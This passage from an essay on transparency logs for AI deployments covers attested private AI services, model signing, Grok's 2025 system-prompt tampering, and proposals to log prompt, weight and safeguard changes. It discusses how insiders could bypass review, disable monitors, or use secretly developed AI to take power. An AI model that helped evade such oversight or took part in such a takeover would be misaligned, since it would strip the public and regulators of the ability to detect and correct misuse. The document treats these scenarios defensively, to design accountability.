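Google introduced a comparable service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes how the service runs Gemini models on Google's own chips and uses remote attestation and encryption to connect users' devices to protected machines. NCC Group also reviewed this system, and its *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* says the work included the cryptography of the "T-Log", Google's transparency log. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the reviewers found three problems with attestation and a way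 to identify users from the timing of their requests under certain conditions. Google considered the timing problem a low risk because so many people use the system at once.

At launch, Google gave outsiders less to check than Apple or Meta did. Google said in a technical brief that an external auditor, NCC Group, had validated the design of the first release, and that "deeper independent verifiability" would come later. Users therefore relied mainly on the auditor's opinion of a system that Google could keep changing.

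Apple runs its own log, though a Merkle tree gives it cryptographic protection against later changes. Meta's log has an outside operator, but little stops that operator from rewriting the history. A log with both an outside operator and a Merkle tree would be better than either, and independent witnesses would make it even stronger.

These services are also a small part of the market. *The Day the Provider* (2026), a legal analysis of Meta's extension of Private Processing to whole chats, asks whether companies that mainly sell chatbots could and should adopt the same architecture. Incognito Chat suggests that a general-purpose assistant can use it, at least technically. The case for adopting it is less obvious for a company mainly concerned about misuse, because a company that cannot read conversations has fewer ways to notice harmful uses of its model.

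### Signing the model itself

Logs can also record AI models that people download and run themselves. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue that the current way of sharing open models is risky. For example, an attacker could replace a popular model with malware, or a developer could unknowingly train one on poisoned data. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses.

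Their proposal uses Sigstore, a free service that many open-source projects use to sign software. A developer who wants to publish a model would do the following:

1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model and makes a list of the names and hashes.
2. It generates a new key pair, and the developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address.
3. Sigstore's own CA issues a certificate that links the account to the public key. It is valid for only a few minutes.
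4. The software signs the list, records the signature in Sigstore's public log, and deletes the private key.

Anyone who downloads the model can rehash the files and check the signature, the account name and the log entry. Since the list includes the files' names, it avoids the problem that Trail of Bits found in Meta's hashes. Developers don't have to protect a signing key for years, and they can watch the log for signatures made in their name, as domain owners can watch for certificates issued for their domains.

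Meiklejohn and colleagues would go further and let developers prove facts about their training data. This could be valuable because a signature on the finished model shows only who published it and that nobody has altered it since, not whether it has a hidden flaw.

Model signing also does not show what a company is running on its servers, so a company could publish a signed model and answer users' questions with a different one. Remote attestation can, in principle, show what is running. If a service's log listed the hash of a publicly available model, anyone could download the model, calculate its hash and check that the two match. The Llama model in Meta's early summaries was publicly available, so outsiders might have been able to do this, but only if they had exactly the files Meta had hashed.

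### What these logs reveal about control of a model

Suppose a Meta employee changed the system prompt for Incognito Chat so that the model recommended Meta's products. Phones would accept the change only if the new prompt's hash were in Cloudflare's log. An outsider who read the log could see that Meta had registered a new prompt, and when, but could not read the prompt, so they could not distinguish this change from a spelling correction.

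For the kinds of change that matter most, Private Processing gives outsiders the following information:

| Change | In the log | Available later |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Hash and time | The binary, to eligible researchers |
| Model | Hash and time | Nothing promised |
| System prompt | Hash and time | Nothing promised |
| Thresholds for integrity checks | Hash and time | Unclear |
| Who approved the change, and why | Nothing | Nothing promised |

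If somebody leaked a prompt, anyone with an exact copy could still hash it and look for a match in the log. If they found one, Meta could not plausibly deny having registered the prompt. A court or regulator that obtained the private files could verify them the same way. The unresolved problem with file names would weaken this evidence slightly, because the hashes would confirm the text of the prompts but not which one the service had used in a given situation.

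The absence of an entry may be even more informative, as it was for Chrome's users after the eMudhra incident. If users notice the model behaving differently and the log has no new model, prompt or other artifact, a new version is probably not the cause. This conclusion depends on the hardware, the app and Cloudflare all working as they should, and it has two exceptions. If several versions are valid at once, Meta can switch between them without a new entry. When the model searches the web, its answers depend on results from outside the TEE, which no log covers.

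The log lists what Meta's servers are allowed to run, not what they ran for a particular person. Users who turn on the export feature can get closer to a record of that, because their reports contain attestation data for the machines that handled their requests. Anonymous routing should make it difficult for Meta to give one chosen person a different prompt, although Hess and colleagues found that it might still be possible to single out users by region.

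Apple, Meta and Google designed these systems to show whether anyone at the company can read what a user sends. For that purpose, a phone must check that the code cannot leak data, but it matters little who approved the latest prompt. Hess and colleagues recommended that two engineers from separate teams approve every new entry for the server software, one responsible for the contents and one for security. Even if Meta follows that advice, the entry contains a hash, a time and Cloudflare's signature, but no record of either engineer.

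## Which decisions about an AI deployment could be logged publicly?

An entry in WhatsApp's log shows that Meta registered a new prompt, but not who approved it or why. A log meant to reveal misuse of an AI system would also have to record each decision to change what the system runs, whose instructions it follows or which safeguards apply to it, and who made that decision. In May 2025 somebody made such a decision about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Outsiders noticed the effects the same day, but xAI did not tell them who was responsible.

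### Grok's instructions in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the bot that answers users on X. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded them (Newsday, 2025).

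Golbeck also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. If so, outsiders caught the change because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on 15 May, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok's instructions told it to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, blaming an employee who had not asked anyone for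 confirmation. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculated that Musk had ordered the May change, but admitted it had no proof.

xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The publication was a real improvement, and it soon had a test. Over the 4 July weekend, outsiders could see that xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

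But xAI blamed different instructions, saying that an update had accidentally restored old text, including a line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison points out that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public history contained only what someone remembered or chose to copy. Willison (2025) recorded that month that xAI did publish a later fix, which told Grok to form its own view instead of looking up Musk's.

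Around May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated summary of the GitHub project, said the project had last changed six months earlier. If that is right, xAI had either not changed Grok's prompts in that time or stopped copying them to GitHub. Nobody outside the company could tell which from the published files.

Even if xAI had published every prompt, there would have been other ways to influence Grok. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that further training or some other control was responsible. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about such controls.

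The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covered eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI shared the system prompts of their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its apps, not to the interface (API) that other companies' software uses to access its models.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine companies that offer models through an API. They tried to match each company's latest safety evaluation to the model its customers were getting. None of the nine, which included xAI, published enough for an outsider to confirm that this was the model that had been evaluated. Model names can also mislead. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

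### Five decisions worth recording

Grok's prompt was a crude tool for influencing people, and someone seeking power could find a more effective one. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that a chatbot could subtly guide millions of users towards its owner's opinions. It also describes a hypothetical, far more capable system instructed to obey the company's chief executive even when the orders conflict with its ethics. Someone with such aims would probably need at least one of the decisions in this table. The roles are guesses at a typical arrangement, since companies divide authority differently.

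| Decision | Who decides | What an entry could contain | Who could refuse to proceed without it | Who could judge it improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put new weights into service | Executives or a release committee | Hash of the weights, evaluation reports, approvers | Cloud companies that host the model; business customers | Evaluators who tested those weights |
| Change the system prompt | An engineer and a reviewer | Hash of the prompt, its scope, a date for publishing the text | The machines that run the model; users' apps | Anyone, once the text is public |
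| Switch off a safeguard or monitor | The safety team, or an executive who overrules it | Which safeguard, for which users, why, until when | The machines that run the model | Safety staff; outside auditors |
| Grant access to a less restricted model | Senior managers | Type of recipient, purpose, hash of the model, expiry date | The system that issues login credentials | Regulators; auditors |
| Exempt a customer or agency from a rule | Executives and lawyers | The rule, type of customer, reason, expiry date | The system that applies the rule | Courts; legislators; an agency's own inspectors |

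Prompts are the easiest of these to judge because they are in plain language. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so outsiders have to rely on tests. An entry for new weights should therefore identify the evaluations that justified the release and confirm that the tested model had the same hash as the released one. Abraham and Bucknall could not find this link at any company.

A company can weaken or remove a safeguard without changing the model's weights, for example by loosening a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or stopping the software that watches for misuse. Abraham and Bucknall note that many changes happen in these surrounding systems, while current rules mainly concern the model itself. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to switch off a faulty filter quickly. Logging the change with an expiry date would let them do so, and a monitor could raise an alarm if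 no later entry recorded that the filter was back on by then.

Decisions about access and exemptions are harder to publish because they concern particular customers. A company could publish the type of recipient, such as "national government agency", and publish the name only as a separate hash that a court could later check. Governments may well refuse even this much disclosure, and insiders might find ways around it.

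### Who would play the browser's part?

The roles in Certificate Transparency have rough counterparts in an AI deployment:

| Role | For certificates | For an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | CA | AI company, acting through its approvers |
| Signed statement | Certificate | Approval of a change |
| Log operator | Google, Cloudflare and others | An organisation outside the AI company |
| Relying party | Browser | Customer's software, cloud host, or the machine running the model |
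| Monitor | Domain owner or a paid service | Researchers, journalists, customers, regulators |
| Enforcer | Root program | Regulator or a large customer |

The relying party matters most, because CAs began logging consistently only when browsers refused unlogged certificates. A user's app can make the same check for AI, but the AI company usually writes the app. A bank or government department that connects its own software to a model is more independent. A cloud company such as Amazon is also more independent, because it hosts models from several developers, and it could refuse to load weights that have no log entry.

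The machine running the model could also refuse, if attestation let outsiders confirm that its software contained the rule. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built CORDE, a system that works this way for a different decision, the release of a user's data. For example, when an AI agent inside a protected environment needs to send part of a private conversation to a search engine, the software first sends the exact data, the recipient and the reason to a log in a separate protected environment. It contacts the search engine only after the log confirms that it has stored the entry. If the log is unavailable, the software sends nothing to the search engine.

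A dishonest company could run two genuine logs, record disclosures in one and show users the other. Both would pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by having each log create its own key pair and never reveal the private key. Each copy of the AI software is permanently tied to one log's public key. Users check that key before they send any data, and again when they read the records, so they know it is the same log. In tests on agent tasks with frequent outside requests, recording every disclosure added 0.44% to the time taken. A company changes its prompts far less often than an agent contacts outside services, so recording every prompt change should add almost no time.

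### One prompt change, from approval to alarm

The following example is an illustration. No company is known to run such a system.

A company's public assistant runs on attested machines. On a Monday morning, an engineer adds a line to its system prompt that tells it to favour the company's own products. The company wants to keep the text private for a week, so its software makes a commitment, a hash that fixes the text without revealing it:

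commitment = SHA-256(*r* ‖ prompt)

Here *r* is a secret random string of 32 bytes. Without it, somebody who had the previous prompt could guess small edits, hash each one and look for a match. The entry reads:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | System prompt change |
| Scope | Public assistant, all users |
| Previous commitment | 41d0…7e |
| New commitment | c83a…19 |
| Takes effect | Monday, 10:00 |
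| Text due | Following Monday, 10:00 |
| Approver 1 | Key 17, product team, with signature |
| Approver 2 | Key 42, safety team, with signature |

Each approver signs all the fields above the signatures. The log has a public register that links each key to a team, and the company keeps a private list of the people who hold them. The change then goes through these steps:

1. At 09:45 the company sends the entry to a log run by another organisation. The log checks that both signatures are valid and come from different teams. It adds the entry to its tree, collects signatures from witnesses on the new tree head, and returns an inclusion proof.
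2. At 10:00 the machines running the assistant receive the new prompt, *r*, the entry and the proof. They recompute the commitment and check the signatures. If anything is missing or wrong, they keep using the old prompt.
3. At 10:02 a customer's software connects. The machine's attestation report contains the commitment c83a…19. The software finds it in a valid log entry with the right scope and sends its question. It would have disconnected if there had been no entry.
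4. At 10:05 a monitor reads the log and tells its subscribers that the prompt has changed for all users. It asks the assistant a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with last week's. The assistant now recommends the company's products more often, which is suspicious but could have another cause.
5. The following Monday the company publishes the prompt and *r*. The monitor hashes them, gets c83a…19, and finds the new line. It raises an alarm, with two signatures as evidence that the product and safety teams' keys approved the text.

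The company might instead publish a version without the embarrassing line. That version's hash would not match the one in the log entry, so the monitor could prove that the published text was not the one logged. If the company published nothing, the public could see that it had missed the deadline.

Some prompts contain material that should stay secret for longer. AI Futures Project discusses a list of the most dangerous bomb-making methods that a model must never mention. It would let a company redact such a passage if outside experts confirmed that it was harmless to users. The company could commit to each section of the prompt separately and publish all but the redacted one. Prompts can also vary with the user's settings and past conversations. Grok's published prompt includes some passages only if search or memory is switched on. The log would therefore have to record the template and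 the rules for filling it in, rather than the final text, which would often contain private data.

### The same system at xAI

Publishing hashes alone would probably not have helped in May 2025. Whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed code review, and could also have bypassed a log that relied on the same staff to submit entries. But under step 2, Grok's machines would have rejected a prompt without two valid signatures and kept using the old one.

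If the person did have two approvers' signatures, or had stolen their keys, the change would have worked, but the log would have had a public entry for the bot that replies on X from about 3:15 a.m. Toler and Golbeck could have connected the strange answers to that entry the same day, without waiting for xAI's explanation. People could also have used the signatures to check that explanation, because a change with two valid approvals is hard to call unauthorised unless somebody stole the keys. The signatures would not have shown whether a more senior person had told the approvers to sign.

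With a public log of prompts, the text reintroduced in July would have needed its own entry, and xAI would have had to publish the text matching that entry. The public history would then have included the line that Willison could not find. In April, Grok's answers changed but its prompt reportedly did not, so explaining that change would have required entries for weights and safeguards as well. If the log had shown new weights and no new prompt, outsiders would have known to examine the weights.

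### Proposals for audit trails and registers

Several existing proposals would record more than this example does, but fewer people could read the records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closest to providing a list of decisions. It describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and prompt were in use that day, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. At many companies this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several tracking tools.

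Their audit trail collects this information in one place. Software automatically records technical events, such as a new deployment or a changed prompt. People record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements that a requirement has been met. A waiver entry would suit the exemptions and suspended safeguards in the earlier table, because it records the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any time limit. An industry could also require a recorded approval before any deployment.

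Ojewale and colleagues published a small working version in Python. It links events in a hash chain, the method Trail of Bits suggested for Cloudflare's log. But an insider who controls the whole file could change an old event and recompute the later hashes, or delete the newest events, and the chain would still pass verification. To detect this, the auditor needs a recent hash from outside the company. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping or transparency service as an option, but a public log would need one.

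They also describe a compromise between openness and secrecy, in which a company publishes a signed pointer to an internal event, along with a few harmless details and the hashes of the relevant files. An auditor with access to the full record could later confirm that it matches the pointer. The entry in the worked example could serve as such a pointer, while the approvers' names and the discussion behind the change stay in the internal trail.

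Governments could keep their own registers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each advanced model with a national government before releasing it. The entry would describe the model's size, training data, computing power, evaluations and security, among other things. It would be confidential, and developers would review it twice a year. The proposal handles enforcement well, because other companies would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as browsers check for SCTs. Developers who did not comply could also face fines based on their turnover. But a register reviewed twice a year would have missed Grok's prompt change, which lasted less than a day.

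The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give regulators a report that describes how they intend a model to behave and includes its system prompt. A regulator can compare this report with what the model did in an incident, but the report records the prompt at only one point in time, and the prompt may change overnight.

Developers could also report whether their models behave as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents, known as model specs, that set out the intended behaviour. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers regularly publish test results for each behaviour, describe serious violations, and explain how they prevent unauthorised changes. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 did not mention measures against unauthorised prompt changes, although Grok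 had already had several incidents involving its prompt. xAI's GitHub page gave no proof that the published prompt was the one in use. Chan suggests providing this proof through attestation, which might reduce performance.

AI Futures Project would make prompts and specs public by law and rely on existing penalties for corporate lying, along with rewards and protection for whistleblowers. This needs no special hardware, and it would probably deter large public companies from keeping a secret second spec that many employees knew about. It is weaker against one person acting alone at night. AI Futures Project also concedes that a patient company could avoid a prompt rule by training a bias into the model.

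All these schemes need a rule for which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall propose that new capabilities, drift in a model's behaviour or changes to certain components should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. A component rule is the easiest to automate, because software only has to check whether a file's hash has changed. But it would also flag every spelling correction, and people can miss important entries when a log produces more alerts than they can read, as Cloudflare's missed certificates show. Monitors could rank entries by how much the assistant's answers changed, as in step 4, though a well-hidden instruction might not change the answers to the test questions.

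Other projects record what an AI system does rather than who controls it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of Merkle tree as Certificate Transparency to log the actions of AI agents on a person's own computer, along with the owner's approvals. The log is meant to restrain the agent, but someone with full control of the machine could rebuild the tree. *AEX* (2026) adds signatures to the requests and answers sent through an AI company's API. These let a customer detect tampering in transit, but they do not rule out a hidden prompt or show which weights produced the answer.

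### A recorded answer can still be wrong

A survey of how cryptography and AI might help each other explains why records of this kind have limited value. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish several reasons to distrust an automated decision. The program may not do what people want, it may be running on the wrong input, or somebody may have tampered with the output. Attestation and related methods can certify that

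output = program(input)

This deals with tampering, but not with a bad program. The certificate also does not show that the input is true. For example, it can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 would have passed this check. If xAI's machines had been attested, each reply could have come with a valid certificate showing that Grok's model had produced it from the prompt then in force. People who take "verified" to mean "reliable" could have trusted those replies more. An accurate label would identify only the model and prompt that produced the answer.

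A log of decisions can establish that a particular prompt was in force at a particular time, that certain keys approved it, and that the company has not since replaced the text with a more flattering one. It cannot show whether the AI's answers were good. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a sequence of events does not prove that one caused another. If an entry was logged at 3:15 a.m. and the AI gave strange answers later that morning, there would be good reason to suspect a connection, but finding the cause would take experiments.

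xAI did such experiments in July 2025. Its engineers tested the effect of individual instructions until they had identified the lines responsible, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Outsiders could repeat this work if they had the exact prompt and access to the same model, and a log would tell them whether they did. They might also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that could discourage independent testing, and propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

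## What could insiders still hide?

A log with outside checks could stop one engineer from secretly changing a public assistant. It is weaker against the people in charge, who may choose the approvers, control the machines, or keep a model away from customers.

### Models that only insiders use

A browser can reject an unlogged certificate because the CA does not own the browser. When a company or government runs a model only for its own use, it owns every machine and program that could reject an unlogged deployment. No customers connect to the model, so no outside software checks for a log entry.

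*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay, predicts that companies would hide AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, while using it to speed up their own research. It guesses that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expects them to keep AGI hidden for longer. In this scenario, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and US officials would decide which warnings to act on. Those leaders and officials could also instruct the system to help them take power.

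The EU's AI Act covers only some internal use. It counts a system as "put into service" when its provider starts using it for its intended purpose, even if nobody else uses it. But according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company using an unreleased model to develop the next one could plausibly claim this exemption.

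A hardware check could substitute for the outside customer. Chips could be designed to load a large model only if someone outside the company had signed a log entry for it. Chip makers designed today's attestation to protect a customer from whoever hosts the machine, and an owner who is also the only user can leave it switched off. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of the company's chips. If sales records showed that the company had bought 100,000 AI chips and only 97,000 were sending reports, inspectors could ask about the other 3,000. Attestation also needs to become more reliable, since it was involved in four of the eight most serious findings in Trail of Bits' review of Meta's system. Whoever held the outside signing key could halt the company's work, so their use of it would also need oversight.

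Resident evaluators, who work inside the company on behalf of an outside body, could notice projects missing from the log by comparing it with computing bills and asking staff what each model was for. But they depend on the company for access, and may become too friendly with the people they are checking. One safeguard would be for them to publish a short signed statement every week that they had received the access they were promised. It would reveal no secrets, and outsiders would notice if it stopped.

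Whistleblowers need no special access, but they are less likely to come forward from a small project. If, for illustration, each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 99% if 500 people know it and 26% if 30 do. The essay predicts that AI will make such small projects possible by doing work that used to need more staff. It also predicts that company leaders would tell the White House the secret, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit them. This is speculation, but the leaders would have a real incentive.

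The essay's remedy is to make companies promise openness in advance. Once their models reached agreed benchmark scores, they would publish their internal systems' best results and an argument for why those systems were safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. This access would partly supply the check that browsers perform on certificates, because the researchers' software could require a log entry before connecting. It would not expose a model that the company also hid from the researchers.

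### When the same people control every key

In the worked example, the product team and the safety team both had to sign a prompt change. If the same administrators manage both teams' accounts, build the software and submit entries to the log, one of them may be able to produce both signatures. The log, the witnesses and the machines would then accept the entry as valid. DigiNotar had a similar weakness, since one administrator password gave access to all its CA servers.

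More signatures help little if they share a weak point. Suppose each of three approvers has a 10% chance of letting a bad change through, independently of the others, and there is a 5% chance that an intruder or insider controls the system that issues all their keys. The chance that a bad change gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

A fourth approver on the same system would reduce this only to about 5.0%. If one of the original three instead kept their key outside the company, someone who controlled the company's system would still have to get past that person:

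0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.6%

The inputs are invented, but they show why an outside approver is more useful than another internal one. That approver also needs to see the actual change rather than a description of it. For software, the approver needs to be able to rebuild the program from its source code, which Meta's reviewers could not do.

AI companies should not choose their own approvers. If any of ten firms could sign, a company could go to the most lenient one, and careful firms would lose business. Certificates have the same weakness, because browsers accept certificates from any CA they trust. A regulator could assign the approvers instead, perhaps at random.

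Independent witnesses can stop a log from showing different histories to different readers, but they will still sign a tree that contains a false entry. Ojewale and colleagues suggest separate signatures for each person or organisation that writes to an audit trail, and a ledger run by a neutral party when several companies are involved. This makes it harder to write an entry in someone else's name, but the neutral party still has to rely on others for accurate information.

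If a model starts giving out dangerous instructions at night, the company cannot wait until morning for outside approval. Two insiders could sign an emergency change that lasts 24 hours, after which the machines would return to the previous version unless the outside approver had agreed to the change. The log would publicly show the number of emergencies, so declaring one every week would attract attention, but an insider could still misuse the exception for up to a day.

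### Entries that outsiders cannot read

A hash shows that a model or prompt has changed, but not whether the new version favours its owner. In the worked example, the company published the prompt after a week, but the acceptable delay depends on the harm the prompt could do. A week may be short enough for a prompt that promotes the company's products, but too long for one that misleads voters three days before an election.

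Delayed disclosure also fails if the company misses its deadline, because the public has no way to recover the text. To prevent this, the machine that loads the prompt could encrypt a copy, and several outside organisations could each hold a piece of the key. The usual method for splitting a key is secret sharing. If any two holders should be able to recover the key, the software draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's numerical value, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round, so that a single point gives no hint. With a parabola instead of a line, it takes three holders. If five organisations held the pieces and any three could open the text, the company could not block publication alone, and no single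 holder could leak it.

Companies will rarely publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders need other evidence. Reviewers under confidentiality agreements could test a model and sign a public statement giving its hash and the results. They might find something serious and be unable to talk about it, so their contract should guarantee their right to publish one of a few standard verdicts, including "failed" and "we did not get enough access". Even reviewers with good access may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

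Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for reviewers. Allen and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they know a secret without disclosing it, and related proofs that a computation was done correctly. In principle, a company could prove that a model with weights matching a logged hash achieved a certain score on a public test, without revealing the weights, though the proof would cover only what the test measures. Checking such a proof usually takes much less computing power than repeating the computation, but producing one for a large model takes a lot.

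### The closed section of the EU's database

The law sometimes lets uses of AI stay out of public logs. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets into a school. Providers must register systems for these uses in an EU database, and public authorities must also register their use of them. A private company that only uses somebody else's system does not have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database.

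Most of the database will be public under *Article 71* of the Act. But paragraph 4 of *Article 49* moves high-risk systems for biometrics, policing, migration, asylum and border control into "a secure non-public section" when authorities use them in law enforcement or migration. Only the European Commission and designated national authorities may read these entries, and *Recital 131*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits each national authority to its own country's section.

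The closed entries also contain less information than ordinary entries. The next table compares the two, using the fields listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Information | Ordinary entry | Policing or migration entry |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the provider and the system | Public | Regulators only |
| Intended purpose | Public | Regulators only |
| Public authority using the system | Public | Regulators only |
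| Data used and basic operating logic | Public | Left out |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | Public | Left out |
| Instructions for use | Public | Left out |
| Summaries of impact assessments | Public | Left out |

So even a regulator who opens the entry will not learn from it how the system works or what the police concluded about its effect on people's rights.

Providers must also register a system that is on the high-risk list, even if they have decided that it poses no significant risk. The 2026 amending law, published on EUR-Lex, calls this registration "crucial" for public accountability. A closed entry omits the legal ground for the provider's decision, although national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

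One can reasonably argue for some secrecy, since a smuggler who knew which signs a border system looked for could try to avoid them. But the rule hides each system's existence as well as its details, so someone wrongly stopped may not know that software was involved. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* quotes Romain Lanneau, a researcher at the civil liberties group, who objects that police will judge for themselves whether their experiments are legal. Lanneau expects the next decade to show whether lawsuits and journalism can make up for the exceptions.

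The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so they do not appear even in the closed section.

The timetable is confusing because the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, but not the article on registration:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to register formally applies |
| Second half of 2027 | The Commission is due to open the database |
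| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for listed high-risk uses apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI in the EU's own large border and policing databases must comply, if it was in use before August 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* describes the registration duty as "formally" applicable since August 2026. But there is nowhere to register until the database opens, a delay reported in Henning's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026). The rules that define a high-risk system also do not apply until December 2027, as the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms.

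The delay may encourage some organisations to deploy risky systems early, because older systems escape many of the rules. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warns of this incentive in Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Private users can remain exempt from those rules until the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case, but a police force could use a system for more than three years before then.

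The database will also lack some properties of a log. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but Article 71 does not require the Commission to preserve earlier versions or prove that nobody has altered them. Under the recital, providers should register "any substantial modification", which would probably not include most prompt changes. The Commission could publish a signed tree head for the closed section every day while keeping its entries secret. The public would learn roughly how many entries the section held, and years later a court could check whether an agency had registered a system before using it.

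### Punishing a state, or a system nobody can replace

Browser makers could stop trusting Symantec's certificates because Symantec had no power over them and its customers could get certificates elsewhere. A state that misuses its own AI is in a stronger position. A police force may answer to the same government that funds its regulator, and secrecy laws may stop the regulator from publishing what it finds. Foreign browser makers could stop trusting the Dutch state's certificates in 2011, but a state agency can use AI internally without acceptance from anyone abroad.

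Courts and legislatures are the most obvious alternatives. A judge can order an agency to stop using a system or reject evidence that came from it, and a legislature can cut the agency's budget. A sealed log would help both by giving them a specific entry to demand and making it harder for the agency to claim that no record existed. Developers also have some power, since they could refuse to serve an agency that did not log its changes, although a government could pressure them or build its own model.

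One commenter on the essay about secret AGI doubts that openness would help much, arguing that whoever sets the system's goals will hold the power and that a president who learned the truth might take over that role from the company. This is a serious objection to relying on a log against a government that already ignores its courts and legislature. Openness is probably more useful earlier, when officials still need money, votes and the cooperation of staff who do not know their leaders' plans.

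A private company can also become too important to punish severely. If most hospitals in a country depended on one company's model, a regulator could not credibly threaten to switch the model off. The regulator would need smaller penalties, such as fines, a ban on new customers, or an order to return to the last properly approved version. The log would make that order practical, because it would identify the version by its hash, and the hospitals' software could check that the company had obeyed.

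### The costs of openness

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they publish. Competitors could use a log to learn when a new model was coming and how often the current one needed repairs. If an entry showed that a safeguard was off until Thursday, attackers would know to act before then. The company could publish a commitment to the entry immediately and the details after Thursday, but outsiders could not object while the safeguard was off. During that period, only confidential reviewers could check the decision.

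The essay argues that leaders exaggerate how much openness harms security, because powerful rivals will learn the secrets through spying anyway. It notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. The argument is persuasive for large states with good intelligence services, but less so for criminals, who might learn something useful from a public description of a model's dangerous abilities.

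To protect privacy, a log of decisions should not contain anyone's conversations, but a logged exemption for one small customer could identify that customer even without a name. Approvers might face threats if their names were public, which is one reason to publish a team and a key number instead. Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies could use audit records to watch their own workers, and suggest recording who reads the records as well as who writes them.

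Finally, a large log can produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Suppose companies log 10,000 changes a year and one of them is improper. A monitor that flags 90% of improper changes and 2% of proper ones would raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Monitors would have to rank the alarms and could miss a harmful change that looked minor.

### How fast is the harm?

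For harms that build up steadily, the damage is roughly

damage per day × (days until someone notices + days until someone stops it)

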